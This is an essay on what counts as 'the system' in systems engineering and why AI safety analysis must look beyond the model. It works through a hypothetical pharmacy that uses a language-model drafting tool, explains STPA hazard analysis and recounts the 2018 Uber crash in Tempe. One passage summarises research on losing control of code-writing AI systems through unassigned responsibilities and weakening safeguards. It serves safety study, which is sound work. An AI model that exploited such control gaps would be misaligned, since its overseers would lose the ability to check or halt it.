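# What counts as the system: the engineering definition and its use in AI safety

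## What the definition says and what each part of it requires

Systems engineering is the discipline of making many different parts, often including people, work together over the whole life of a product or service, from first concept to retirement. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015, a standard on how organisations develop, run and retire systems, defines a system as a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and IEEE, an association of electrical and electronics engineers, published the standard jointly in 2015. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the definition in several of its publications and notes that the elements include humans and data as well as hardware and software.

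People working on AI safety often say "the system" when they mean the model, that is, the trained network with its weights and architecture. By the engineers' definition, a model in use is one element of a system, alongside the software that feeds it prompts, the data that reach it, and the people who run it or ask it for things. A safety assessment that draws its conclusion from testing the model alone is a model-only analysis. Whether such an analysis can be enough depends in part on what a system is.

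In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, a language model drafts the dosing instruction for the label of each drug a doctor prescribes. The model works from patient data (weight, kidney function, other medicines) that a feed delivers from the hospital's records. A pharmacist reads the draft and approves, corrects or rejects it.

### Elements, interaction, organisation, purpose

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the second edition of the standard, allows ten kinds of element: people, data, hardware, software, processes, procedures, services, facilities, materials and things that occur in nature. A system may contain one or more of these kinds, so the list doesn't require an analyst to include people. A thermostat and a furnace, for example, can form a system with no human element. But an engineer cannot leave the pharmacist out on the ground that a person can't be part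 of a system.

Elements can themselves be systems. NIST's examples of systems range from graphics processor boards to social networking systems, and a social networking system could easily contain a graphics processor board. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a guide to applying the standard, has engineers use the same processes at every level, and the level they are working on becomes the "system-of-interest". An engineer can therefore take a language model as the system-of-interest. This answers one argument against analyzing the model alone, that a model cannot be safe or unsafe because it is only an element. The engineer must then describe the model's purpose and its surroundings, and those surroundings are whatever somebody later connects it to.

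The elements must also interact. ISO/IEC/IEEE call a point where elements meet and "act on or communicate with each other" an interface. In the pharmacy, the feed passes a kidney-function value to the model, the model's draft goes to the pharmacist, and the pharmacist sends back an approval or a correction. A reference book that nobody opens is not an element of this system, because it does not interact with the other elements. Sillitto, Martin and colleagues (2019) distinguish interactions from other relationships, such as ownership or cost, in *Systems Engineering and System Definitions*, a document of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). The hospital's licence to use the model is one of these other relationships.

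In the same document, Sillitto and colleagues class a program as a "conceptual system", a structure of information whose parts relate to one another without interacting, and which shows no behaviour until a physical system runs it. If they are right, the same seems true of a file of model weights, which has no behaviour to assess until hardware runs it and something supplies an input. Every test of a model is therefore a test of a small system, whose elements include the tester's chosen inputs and a harness (the software that connects a model to a task by supplying prompts, memory and tools).

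"Organized" refers to the relationships between the elements, which can matter as much as the elements themselves. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a design as a specification of both. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist reads every draft before the printer produces a label. If the hospital instead had the pharmacist review one label in ten at the end of the day, the elements would be the same and most of the interactions would remain, but few people would call it the same system. Organisation need not be imposed from above. Sillitto and colleagues allow that required behaviour may arise through influence and self-organisation. If the nurses habitually ring the pharmacist about odd-looking labels, that habit is part of the pharmacy's organisation even though no diagram shows it.

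The last part of the definition requires stated purposes. In its explanation of the 2015 wording, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the practical reason that a project team has to understand the purpose before it can define what to build, and can then measure the parts against that purpose from design through to operation. The agency also says the definition covers the solar system, which looks like a slip. The planets interact and keep a regular order, but nobody has stated a purpose for them, so the solar system is not a system on a strict reading of the 2015 wording.

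### Where the wording came from and what has replaced it

An older definition of a system does include the planets. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory, defined a system in 1968 as "a set of elements in interaction". *System (glossary)*, an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), lists his definition alongside the 2015 one. It assigns Bertalanffy's to systems science, where it covers natural, social and technical systems. It assigns the 2015 definition to engineering, and the entry's editors would restrict it to systems that someone creates for a purpose of value to a beneficiary. The engineers kept Bertalanffy's elements and interaction and added organisation and a stated purpose. This made the definition less general, but the stated purpose provides a standard for judging whether a system has failed, which can be applied to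 a pharmacy but not to a river basin.

INCOSE reopened the question in 2016, when it set up a group of its Fellows to review the definitions. A 2018 draft drew more than 350 comments from members, and the board approved a new definition in January 2019. Sillitto and colleagues give the general definition of a system as an arrangement of parts or elements that together show some behaviour or meaning that none of them shows alone. This definition does not mention purpose, so the solar system again counts as a system. Purpose does appear in the narrower definition of an engineered system, which people design or adapt to work in an anticipated operational environment and to achieve "one or more intended purposes" within the constraints that apply.

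This definition replaces the 2015 wording's "stated" with "intended", which concerns what people had in mind rather than what they put on record. It also adds the environment. Sillitto and colleagues call a human-made system artificial but not engineered if nobody properly engineered it. A badly engineered system, in their description, might be one whose designers anticipated its environment poorly. If a ward's staff simply began pasting prescriptions into a chatbot, the ward would have an artificial system but not an engineered one.

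The standard's definition has changed too. ISO (2023) lists the second edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 as published in May 2023; it replaces the 2015 edition and revises the terms. The entry for "system" now begins with "arrangement", as INCOSE's does, instead of "combination". NIST's glossary now includes both versions because one NIST publication uses the INCOSE wording while others keep the 2015 wording.

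It is less clear how much the change affects practice. The 2024 ISO/IEC/IEEE guide that accompanies the new edition still describes a system as a set of interacting elements and advises engineers to start by defining its purpose, boundaries and stakeholders. In their November 2025 release, SEBoK's editors keep all three definitions in use and expect INCOSE's to become the default. For AI in use, the 2015 wording has one advantage over its successors, because it requires somebody to state a purpose, and others can then judge the result against it. The IEC's own vocabulary, Electropedia, does not require a stated purpose. Its 2024 entry for *system*, written for specialists in dependability, describes a combination of interacting parts that "collectively has one or more purposes".

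### Boundary, environment and operator

None of these definitions fixes where a given system ends. Somebody has to decide what counts as part of the system, and the line they draw is the system boundary. Electropedia's notes add that the boundary may be real or abstract, can be flexible and can change over time. Everything outside the boundary that influences the system is its environment. For the pharmacy, this would include a flu season that lengthens the queue or a manufacturer's decision to change the strength of a tablet.

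Other systems lie outside the system-of-interest. An enabling system supports the system-of-interest at some stage of its life but does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation. The pharmacy's enabling systems include the facility where a developer trained the language model and the test bench where the hospital tried the model on old prescriptions. An interoperating system exchanges information with the system-of-interest and uses what it receives. The hospital's records database may be one if the analyst leaves it outside the system-of-interest.

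The 2024 guide also distinguishes a project's span of interest from its span of control, which is useful to anyone who buys a model rather than training it. The span of interest covers the system and its related enabling systems, while the span of control covers the system and only the enabling systems that the project directs. How the developer trained the model is therefore within the hospital's span of interest but outside its span of control.

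The operator is the hardest thing to place. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as the individual or organisation that performs the operations of a system. Three notes follow the definition. One person can be both operator and user, like the pharmacist who runs the drafting tool and also wants a draft from it. An individual operator, together with knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element of the system. An operator may perform operations *on* a system or *of* a system, depending on whether the operating instructions lie within the system boundary.

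That last note makes the operator's position depend on a set of instructions rather than on anything about the person. Suppose the hospital has written a checking procedure and counts it as part of the system. The pharmacist who follows it then performs an operation of the system, and a gap in the procedure is a defect of the system. If the hospital counts the procedure as outside the system, the pharmacist performs operations on a drafting tool, and someone assessing the tool has no reason to look for the gap.

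### Properties of the whole, and safety among them

A wider boundary lets an analyst see properties that result from how elements interact and that no element has by itself. Engineers call these emergent properties. Sillitto and colleagues treat them as what distinguishes systems from everything else, but they leave the word "emergence" out of their definition because it also suggests surprise. Most such properties are not surprising, because engineers select and arrange the parts to produce them.

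Invented numbers show how a property of the whole can behave. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a dangerous error, and *c* the share of those errors that the pharmacist catches. The share of instructions that reach patients with an error in them is then

*e* × (1 − *c*).

With *e* at 2 per cent and *c* at 90 per cent, 0.2 per cent of instructions go out wrong. Suppose the hospital installs a better model and *e* falls to 1 per cent. If *c* stayed the same, the share that go out wrong would halve. But a pharmacist who meets fewer errors may read less closely, and the remaining errors may be more plausible. If *c* drops to 50 per cent, 0.5 per cent of instructions go out wrong, more than twice as many as before, so the system as a whole is worse even though the model is better. But *c* might also rise, if the new model's drafts were easier to check. Because *c* depends on this pharmacist,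 this model and this number of drafts, testing the model alone cannot measure it.

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Because safety is an expectation, a clean record so far does not establish it. Safety also depends on conditions that somebody has to define, so under this definition the claim "this model is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies those conditions.

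An analyst who takes the model as the system-of-interest can complete the claim by adding conditions, such as that the model will receive current patient data and that a qualified pharmacist will read every draft. This is a legitimate claim, and a supplier may have good evidence for it. But the data feed and the pharmacist, though outside the system, are now conditions of the claim, and somebody must check whether those conditions hold in the hospital that buys the model. A note to the definition offers an alternative, freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", which raises the question of who decides what risk is tolerable.

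### Stated purpose and what the system does

The word "stated" conflicts with Stafford Beer's well-known dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer was a British theorist who applied cybernetics (the study of control and communication) to the management of organisations. Sillitto and colleagues cite his *Brain of the Firm* (1972), but for its account of how organisations survive, not for this dictum.

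Beer's dictum has some merit. Suppose the hospital states that its drafting arrangement exists to give patients accurate instructions. A year later, the pharmacist has a long queue and approves each draft in four seconds. Waiting times have fallen, but the error rate has not. An observer who had never read the policy would conclude that the arrangement exists to shorten queues. The observer would be partly right, because the staffing and targets favour shortening the queue, and the policy's wording does not change them. The dictum also guards against a common evasion, in which an organisation responds to evidence of harm by pointing to its good intentions.

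However, if the purpose of a system is defined as whatever the system does, then nothing it does can count as a failure. A pharmacy that poisons one patient a month would have poisoning among its purposes, and the "unintended consequences" that INCOSE wants engineers to minimise would be a contradiction in terms. The definition also doesn't fit the 2024 guide, which has engineers define the purpose before they know the system's structure, because a system that hasn't been built doesn't do anything. Observers may also disagree about what a system does. Sillitto and colleagues point out that what people observe depends on what they can measure and choose to measure, and on the scale at which they do it. For example, someone timing the pharmacy's queues would see that they were shorter, but might miss what happened to the patients at home.

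These objections seem decisive against the dictum as a definition, but not as advice. Engineers can already follow the advice without giving up stated purposes. Sillitto and colleagues describe how they compare the system "as built" with the model of it "as intended", and how after deployment they examine the system's effects in the world and revise the model where it doesn't match what they find. The observed behaviour can then be judged against the stated purpose, and a gap between the two is a finding about the system.

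Neither side settles who gets to state the purpose. ISO/IEC/IEEE count the people a system influences, for good or ill, as stakeholders, and note that some of them can have interests that oppose one another or the system itself. The hospital's director may state that the drafting tool is there to save time, and the chief pharmacist may state that it is there to prevent errors. The patient has probably stated nothing. The phrase "one or more" purposes allows both statements but provides no rule for when they conflict.

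### The pharmacy with two boundaries

To apply the definition in full, an analyst needs a stated purpose, a list of elements, their interactions and a boundary. Two boundaries are defensible here, each with its own purpose. The narrow one includes the drafting tool, whose purpose is to produce a draft that agrees with the prescription and the data the tool receives. The wide one includes the work of dispensing, whose purpose is to give each patient a correct instruction for the prescribed drug.

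| Part | Interaction | Narrow boundary: the drafting tool | Wide boundary: dispensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turns prescription and patient data into a draft | Element | Element |
| Harness | Assembles the prompt and passes on the draft | Element | Element |
| Record feed | Delivers weight, kidney function and other medicines | Interoperating system | Element |
| Pharmacist, with skills and training | Approves, corrects or rejects the draft | Operator, outside the boundary | Element |
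| Checking procedure | Guides what the pharmacist verifies before approval | Environment | Element |
| Prescribing doctor | Sends the prescription | Environment | Environment |
| Patient | Supplies the measurements, follows the label | Environment | Environment |
| Developer's training facility | Produced the model | Enabling system | Enabling system |

The narrow boundary suits the company that supplies the tool. The company sells to many hospitals, and the model and the harness are the only things in the table it can change. It can run the same thousand prescriptions through each new version and compare the results. The wide boundary suits the hospital, which answers for what its patients take and directs everything the wide column counts as an element, except the inner workings of the model. Evidence about the wide system is harder to get. A test needs real pharmacists working at their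 usual pace, and the result may not hold at another hospital, or at the same one after staff cuts.

Whether an event counts as a failure can depend on which of the two boundaries is used. Suppose the feed delivers a month-old kidney-function value, and the patient's kidneys have worsened since. The model drafts a dose that is right for the old value, and the pharmacist sees that it matches the number on the screen and approves it. Within the narrow boundary, nothing has gone wrong, because the draft matches the prescription and the data the tool received. Within the wide boundary, the system has failed at its only purpose, even though the model did what its supplier built it to do and the pharmacist followed the procedure.

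The stated purpose rules out some boundaries, though some critics of the whole approach hold that such lines are arbitrary. If an analyst took the wide purpose but left out the record feed, without making current data a condition, the system's elements could not be relied on to achieve that purpose. But the stated purpose does not settle whether to draw the narrow boundary or the wide one, because each comes with a purpose that its elements can achieve under conditions that someone can write down. For the drafting tool, those conditions would include a limit on the age of the data. A hospital that relies on the supplier's test results has to check that its own feed meets that limit.

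## How to analyse safety when it depends on the whole system

If the pharmacy's record feed delivers a month-old kidney value, the patient can get the wrong dose even though every element works as specified. Traditional safety analysis looks for a broken part, but in this case no part broke. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that such accidents have become more common as designs have grown more complex, and that the older methods are poorly suited to finding them. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her book, quotes her basic insight: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

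### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe whole

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A part fails when it does not meet its requirements. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event that brings an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition instead makes safety an expectation under defined conditions. Neither definition of safety refers to whether the parts meet their specifications.

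Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to cut its descent engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown to the software. They also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which was normal for legs of that design, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, suggest this was left out because the software was not needed at that stage, and its engineers had started it early only to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

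A system can also be safe without being reliable. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable in the engineers' sense, but Leveson reports many cases in which they prevented an accident by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, following the prescribed instructions contributed to the accident. Improving one property can also worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

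The lander's software requirements left out a signal that other engineers expected, so a reliability engineer might reply that the lander had a faulty part after all. This seems right, but most of Leveson's argument still holds, because somebody would have had to consider the legs and the software together to write the better requirement. The reply is even weaker for a language model. Leveson points out that nothing counts as a failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, and nobody has written down what a general-purpose language model should do with every possible prompt. The pharmacy's supplier can at least write a specification, but a draft based on a stale record still meets it.

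Analysts can still study some properties of a system by taking it apart. To find the weight of an aircraft, for example, they can weigh the pieces and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas say this approach works when the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine the interactions in pairs and then combine them. Traditional hazard analysis relies on these conditions when it combines estimates of how likely each part is to fail into a figure for the system. The pharmacy breaks at least two of them, because the pharmacist reads differently depending on how good the drafts have been, which creates a feedback loop.

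The quality of the parts still matters under Leveson's argument. A model that often drafts lethal doses is dangerous under any account of safety, and Leveson and Thomas hold that controlling safety requires controlling both the behaviour of individual components and their interactions.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson's account of how accidents happen is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe while its behaviour stays within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when the controls that should enforce those constraints are inadequate.

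A controller is whatever does the enforcing. It may be a thermostat, a pharmacist, a hospital's management or a regulator. It issues control actions, such as "heat on" or "approve this label", to the process it controls, and receives feedback about the result. To choose an action, it needs a picture of the process, which engineers call the process model ("model" here does not mean a trained network). A thermostat's process model is little more than the current temperature and the set temperature. A person's is a mental model built from training, experience and what the screen shows. The controller also needs a rule for getting from the process model to an action, which for a person may be a written procedure or a habit.

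*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the lander's crash as a loop of this kind. The controller received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. Its picture then showed the craft on the ground, so it disabled the thrusters, which would have been the right action if the craft had landed. Leveson thinks that a mismatch between the controller's picture and the process can usually explain accidents in which no part failed.

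Controllers are themselves controlled, and whoever controls them needs an accurate picture of what they are doing. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff are trained and how well they maintain the safety equipment, while the head of the company needs a broader and less detailed picture. Developers also need an accurate picture, including one of their own development process. Leveson describes how a Milstar satellite was lost because of a typing error in the data that its launch vehicle's software used to steer. Several groups could have caught the error, but each thought that another was testing the software with the real data, and nobody was. A hospital and its supplier could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other checks how old the patient data is.

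STAMP still covers the broken valve and the burst pipe. It requires the investigator to explain why the part broke and why the measures meant to prevent the break or limit its effects did not work. It also allows for change over time. A control that worked when the hospital installed it may stop working after staff cuts, a new version of the model, or a year in which nothing went wrong.

### Four steps, worked on the pharmacy

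System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on STAMP for finding hazards before they lead to an accident. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. In the earlier hospital example, this is the wide boundary.

The first step is to identify losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Two will do for the pharmacy: a patient comes to harm from a drug (L-1), and a patient goes without a drug they need (L-2). The hospital might add a leak of patient data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

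- H-1: The pharmacy releases an instruction that is wrong for the patient's present condition (L-1).
- H-2: The pharmacy has not released an instruction by the time the patient needs the drug (L-2).

H-1 will not always injure somebody, because a patient may notice the doubled dose and ring to ask. But the hospital does not control whether the patient notices, just as a chemical plant does not control whether the wind blows a toxic release away from the town. "The model invents a dose" and "the pharmacist is distracted" would be poor entries on this list because they are causes. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes so early makes it easy to overlook others.

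The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. The pharmacy must release only instructions that are right for the patient's present condition. A further constraint is that if a wrong instruction goes out, the pharmacy must find out and reach the patient before the next dose. The pharmacy as described so far has no way to do that.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with authority running from top to bottom. The chief pharmacist sets the checking procedure and the staffing. The pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects drafts, and can put a hold on a patient's prescriptions until a new blood test comes back. The printer, below the pharmacist, releases the labels. Feedback runs upwards. Drafts and patient data reach the pharmacist's screen, and waiting times reach the chief pharmacist. An arrow means only that a path exists, not that anyone uses it well.

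The drawing already shows two weaknesses. No arrow runs from the patient back to the pharmacist, so the pharmacist doesn't learn how an approved label affected the patient. The pharmacist's screen also takes its data from the same feed as the model, so comparing the draft with the screen cannot reveal an error in the feed.

The language model's place in the diagram is less obvious. The pharmacist can reject its drafts, which puts it below the pharmacist. But *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, found that such positions can change with the rules around a tool. It notes that when a hospital requires its doctors to use an alert system, the system constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. The same could happen in the pharmacy if the hospital demanded a written justification for every rejected draft. The analyst would then have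 to redraw the diagram, even though the software had not changed.

The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four cases. The action may be not taken when it is needed, taken when it would cause a hazard, taken at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. The table shows these cases for two of the pharmacist's actions.

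| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrongly timed or ordered | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a draft | Pharmacist does not approve a correct draft for a drug the patient needs today (H-2) | Pharmacist approves a dose too high for the patient's present kidney function (H-1) | Pharmacist approves a draft before the doctor's change to the prescription arrives (H-1) | Does not apply, since an approval has no duration |
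| Hold prescriptions until a new blood test | Pharmacist places no hold although the patient's kidneys are failing (H-1) | Pharmacist holds a drug that the patient cannot safely miss (H-2) | Pharmacist places the hold after the label has gone out (H-1) | Pharmacist lifts the hold before the result arrives (H-1), or keeps it on long afterwards (H-2) |

Each entry has to describe the circumstances that make the action unsafe, since approving a draft is usually right. These must be the actual circumstances, not what the pharmacist believes them to be. "Approves a dose because the kidney value looks normal" would mix the unsafe action with one possible cause and hide the others. An entry stays even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might not work. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but an analyst can still miss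 a case within one of them.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. One unsafe action is the pharmacist approving a dose too high for the patient's current kidney function. In one scenario, a clinic across town found last week that the patient's kidneys had worsened, but it keeps its results in a database that the feed does not read. The feed delivers last month's value, without a date. The draft and the screen both reflect that value, so the pharmacist believes the patient's kidneys are working well and approves the dose.

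Someone testing the model would rightly mark this draft as correct, and a more accurate model would draft the same dose. The scenario points to repairs in other parts of the system. The feed should also read the clinic's database and attach a date to every value, and the harness should withhold a draft when a value is older than a limit the hospital sets. Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst keep developing the scenario until it explains why the information was wrong or late. An analyst who stopped at "the pharmacist had outdated information" would not have been led to the clinic's database.

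The same unsafe approval could have other causes. The checking procedure may require only that the pharmacist compare the draft with the screen. After months of good drafts, the pharmacist may have stopped reading closely. STPA also covers scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the action doesn't take effect, such as when the pharmacist rejects a draft whose label is already in the printer's queue.

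### How watchful the pharmacist must stay

Safety engineers are familiar with the problem of the pharmacist who stops reading closely. A supervisor's inattention contributed to a real death in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle crashed in Tempe. Such inattention can cancel out the benefit of a better model, as the earlier arithmetic showed. We can use a second set of invented numbers to work out how much inattention the pharmacy could tolerate.

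Suppose a model gets 5 of every 1,000 drafts wrong and the pharmacist catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 1 reaches a patient. A better model gets only 2 in 1,000 wrong, but the pharmacist becomes less watchful and catches only 40 per cent of the errors. On average, 1.2 errors per 1,000 drafts then reach patients.

Let *c* be the pharmacist's new catch rate. The better model reduces harm only if

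2 × (1 − *c*) < 1,

that is, only if *c* stays above 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, the pharmacy is no better off than before. More generally, if the old model made *e*₁ errors and the pharmacist caught a share *c*₁ of them, a new model that makes *e*₂ errors helps only if the new catch rate is above

1 − (*e*₁ ÷ *e*₂) × (1 − *c*₁).

The formula also shows that a large enough improvement in the model outweighs any loss of the pharmacist's attention, at least for errors that the model itself makes. If the new model made fewer than 1 error in 1,000 drafts, the threshold would fall below zero, and the pharmacy would be safer than before even if the pharmacist caught nothing.

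Suppose that stale records cause another 3 drafts in every 1,000 to be wrong for the patient, though correct for the data. The pharmacist catches none of these because the screen shows the same old values. The number of wrong instructions that reach patients then rises from 1 to 4 with the first model, and from 1.2 to 4.2 with the better model. A perfect model would still leave 3. On these numbers, the hospital would do more good by repairing the feed than by replacing the model, and it could not have learned this by testing either model.

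### What STPA has found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems. The first was a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in pre-term infants. The second, in Canada, was an algorithm that learns to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose. The third was storyboard artists' use of text-to-image generators. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen. She then followed the four steps for each system and checked the hazards against published research and with experts.

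The steps carried over to AI. The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, but the first step needed a lot. The artists could lose creativity and diversity, which have no counterpart in the analysis of a braking system. Drawing the boundary tightly around the model was of limited use, because the developers could choose its data and design but had little control over what it learned. Rismani and colleagues also added a kind of loss scenario in which retraining or unplanned uses change the system's abilities after the analysis. Across the cases, people who trained a model often had no way to send feedback to the people who had assembled its data.

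Their clearest argument against model-only analysis comes from the sepsis system. They point out that an audit could find the alert model's accuracy acceptable, and a patient could still die because a doctor trusted the alert too much or misread it. This scenario is plausible, but it comes from the analysis, not from an observed event. They also did not run a component-based method on the same system to see whether it would have missed the hazard.

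In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write code inside the companies that develop them. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes such a system makes in time to prevent serious harm. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in an early design and one for studying how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. They found that published safety frameworks leave some responsibilities unassigned, that a correct order to intervene can come too late, and that safeguards can weaken through routine use even when nothing has failed.

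Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone would have revealed none of this. That is almost true by definition, because testing what a model can do doesn't show who is responsible for what. It matters more whether the hazards are real. The analysis used public documents about a generic company, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. The paper does show that outsiders can use these methods to work out what to ask a company. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

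The handbook makes the boldest claim for STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared it with traditional methods, including fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures, and failure modes and effects criticality analysis, which examines how each part could fail and how badly that would matter. They report that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some evaluations, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

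That last kind of comparison is a good test, because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. Leveson and Thomas's claim is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence, because they are reporting on their own method. They give no figures to support it, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA.

A diagram in slides that INCOSE published in 2018 assigns failures that endanger nobody to a component-based method, and dangers that involve no failure to STPA. Both kinds of method apply when a failure is also dangerous. The diagram does not report a test of how well any of the methods works.

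The stale record shows why such comparisons are hard to judge. An analyst who went through the pharmacy part by part would ask how the feed could fail. If the feed's specification required current data, "delivers an old value" would be an obvious answer. If the specification required the feed to deliver only the latest value it holds, delivering an old value would not count as a failure, and the analyst could well move on. An experienced analyst might notice the problem anyway, but STPA makes this less a matter of luck because it requires the analyst to ask how the pharmacist could form a wrong picture of the patient.

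### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

A full analysis takes time and people who know both the method and the system. Rismani and colleagues count this among the method's limits and suspect that companies without a strong safety culture won't pay for the analysis. This need not contradict the handbook's claim about cost, because STPA may well be cheaper than a fault tree for the same aircraft. But many AI developers would be comparing it with automated tests that they can rerun on each new model. The hospital would have to repeat at least part of its analysis whenever it changed the model, the feed or the staffing.

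The result also depends on who does the analysis, because someone has to decide which losses count, where the system's boundary runs and who controls whom. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would probably have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest loss scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. The method's strength, in their view, is that others can inspect these judgements. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. This would help more with individual oversights than with shared blind spots. If the hospital told three analysts to leave staffing out, for example, agreement between their reports would be little evidence that they had found all the important hazards.

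STPA is also limited because it describes every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues note captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. For example, a junior pharmacist might approve a draft because a senior colleague approved a similar one the day before, without receiving any command or report from that colleague.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that a probability of failure makes sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. This is a good argument against treating the pharmacist's 80 per cent as a fixed property, like the failure rate of a valve. But it doesn't seem to justify avoiding numbers altogether. A hospital can count how many errors its pharmacist catches in a month with a given model and workload, even if the count doesn't apply elsewhere.

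Without such numbers, an analyst can rank hazards by how bad the losses would be but not by how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs, because the public record contained too little to support an estimate. An STPA of the pharmacy would list both the inattentive pharmacist and the stale record, but it would not show whether the hospital should spend its money on the better model or on the feed. To decide, the hospital would have to measure the catch rate with each model in its own pharmacy and count how often the feed delivers an out-of-date value.

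## Operators: the Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and computers. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the software, the operator, the company and the state.

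### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally continue in that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as standing still.

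| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Travels at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | No response |
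| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

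Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. The car slowed a little before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and in this case it was too late.

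The NTSB found that the refusal to brake hard merely to soften an impact made testing more dangerous. Whether removing the delay alone would have saved Herzberg is a matter of inference, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests not. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

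√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and reaching full force would have taken about 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. It would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and let the braking build up four times as fast. With all three changes, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which she might have survived.

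### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own factory-installed emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

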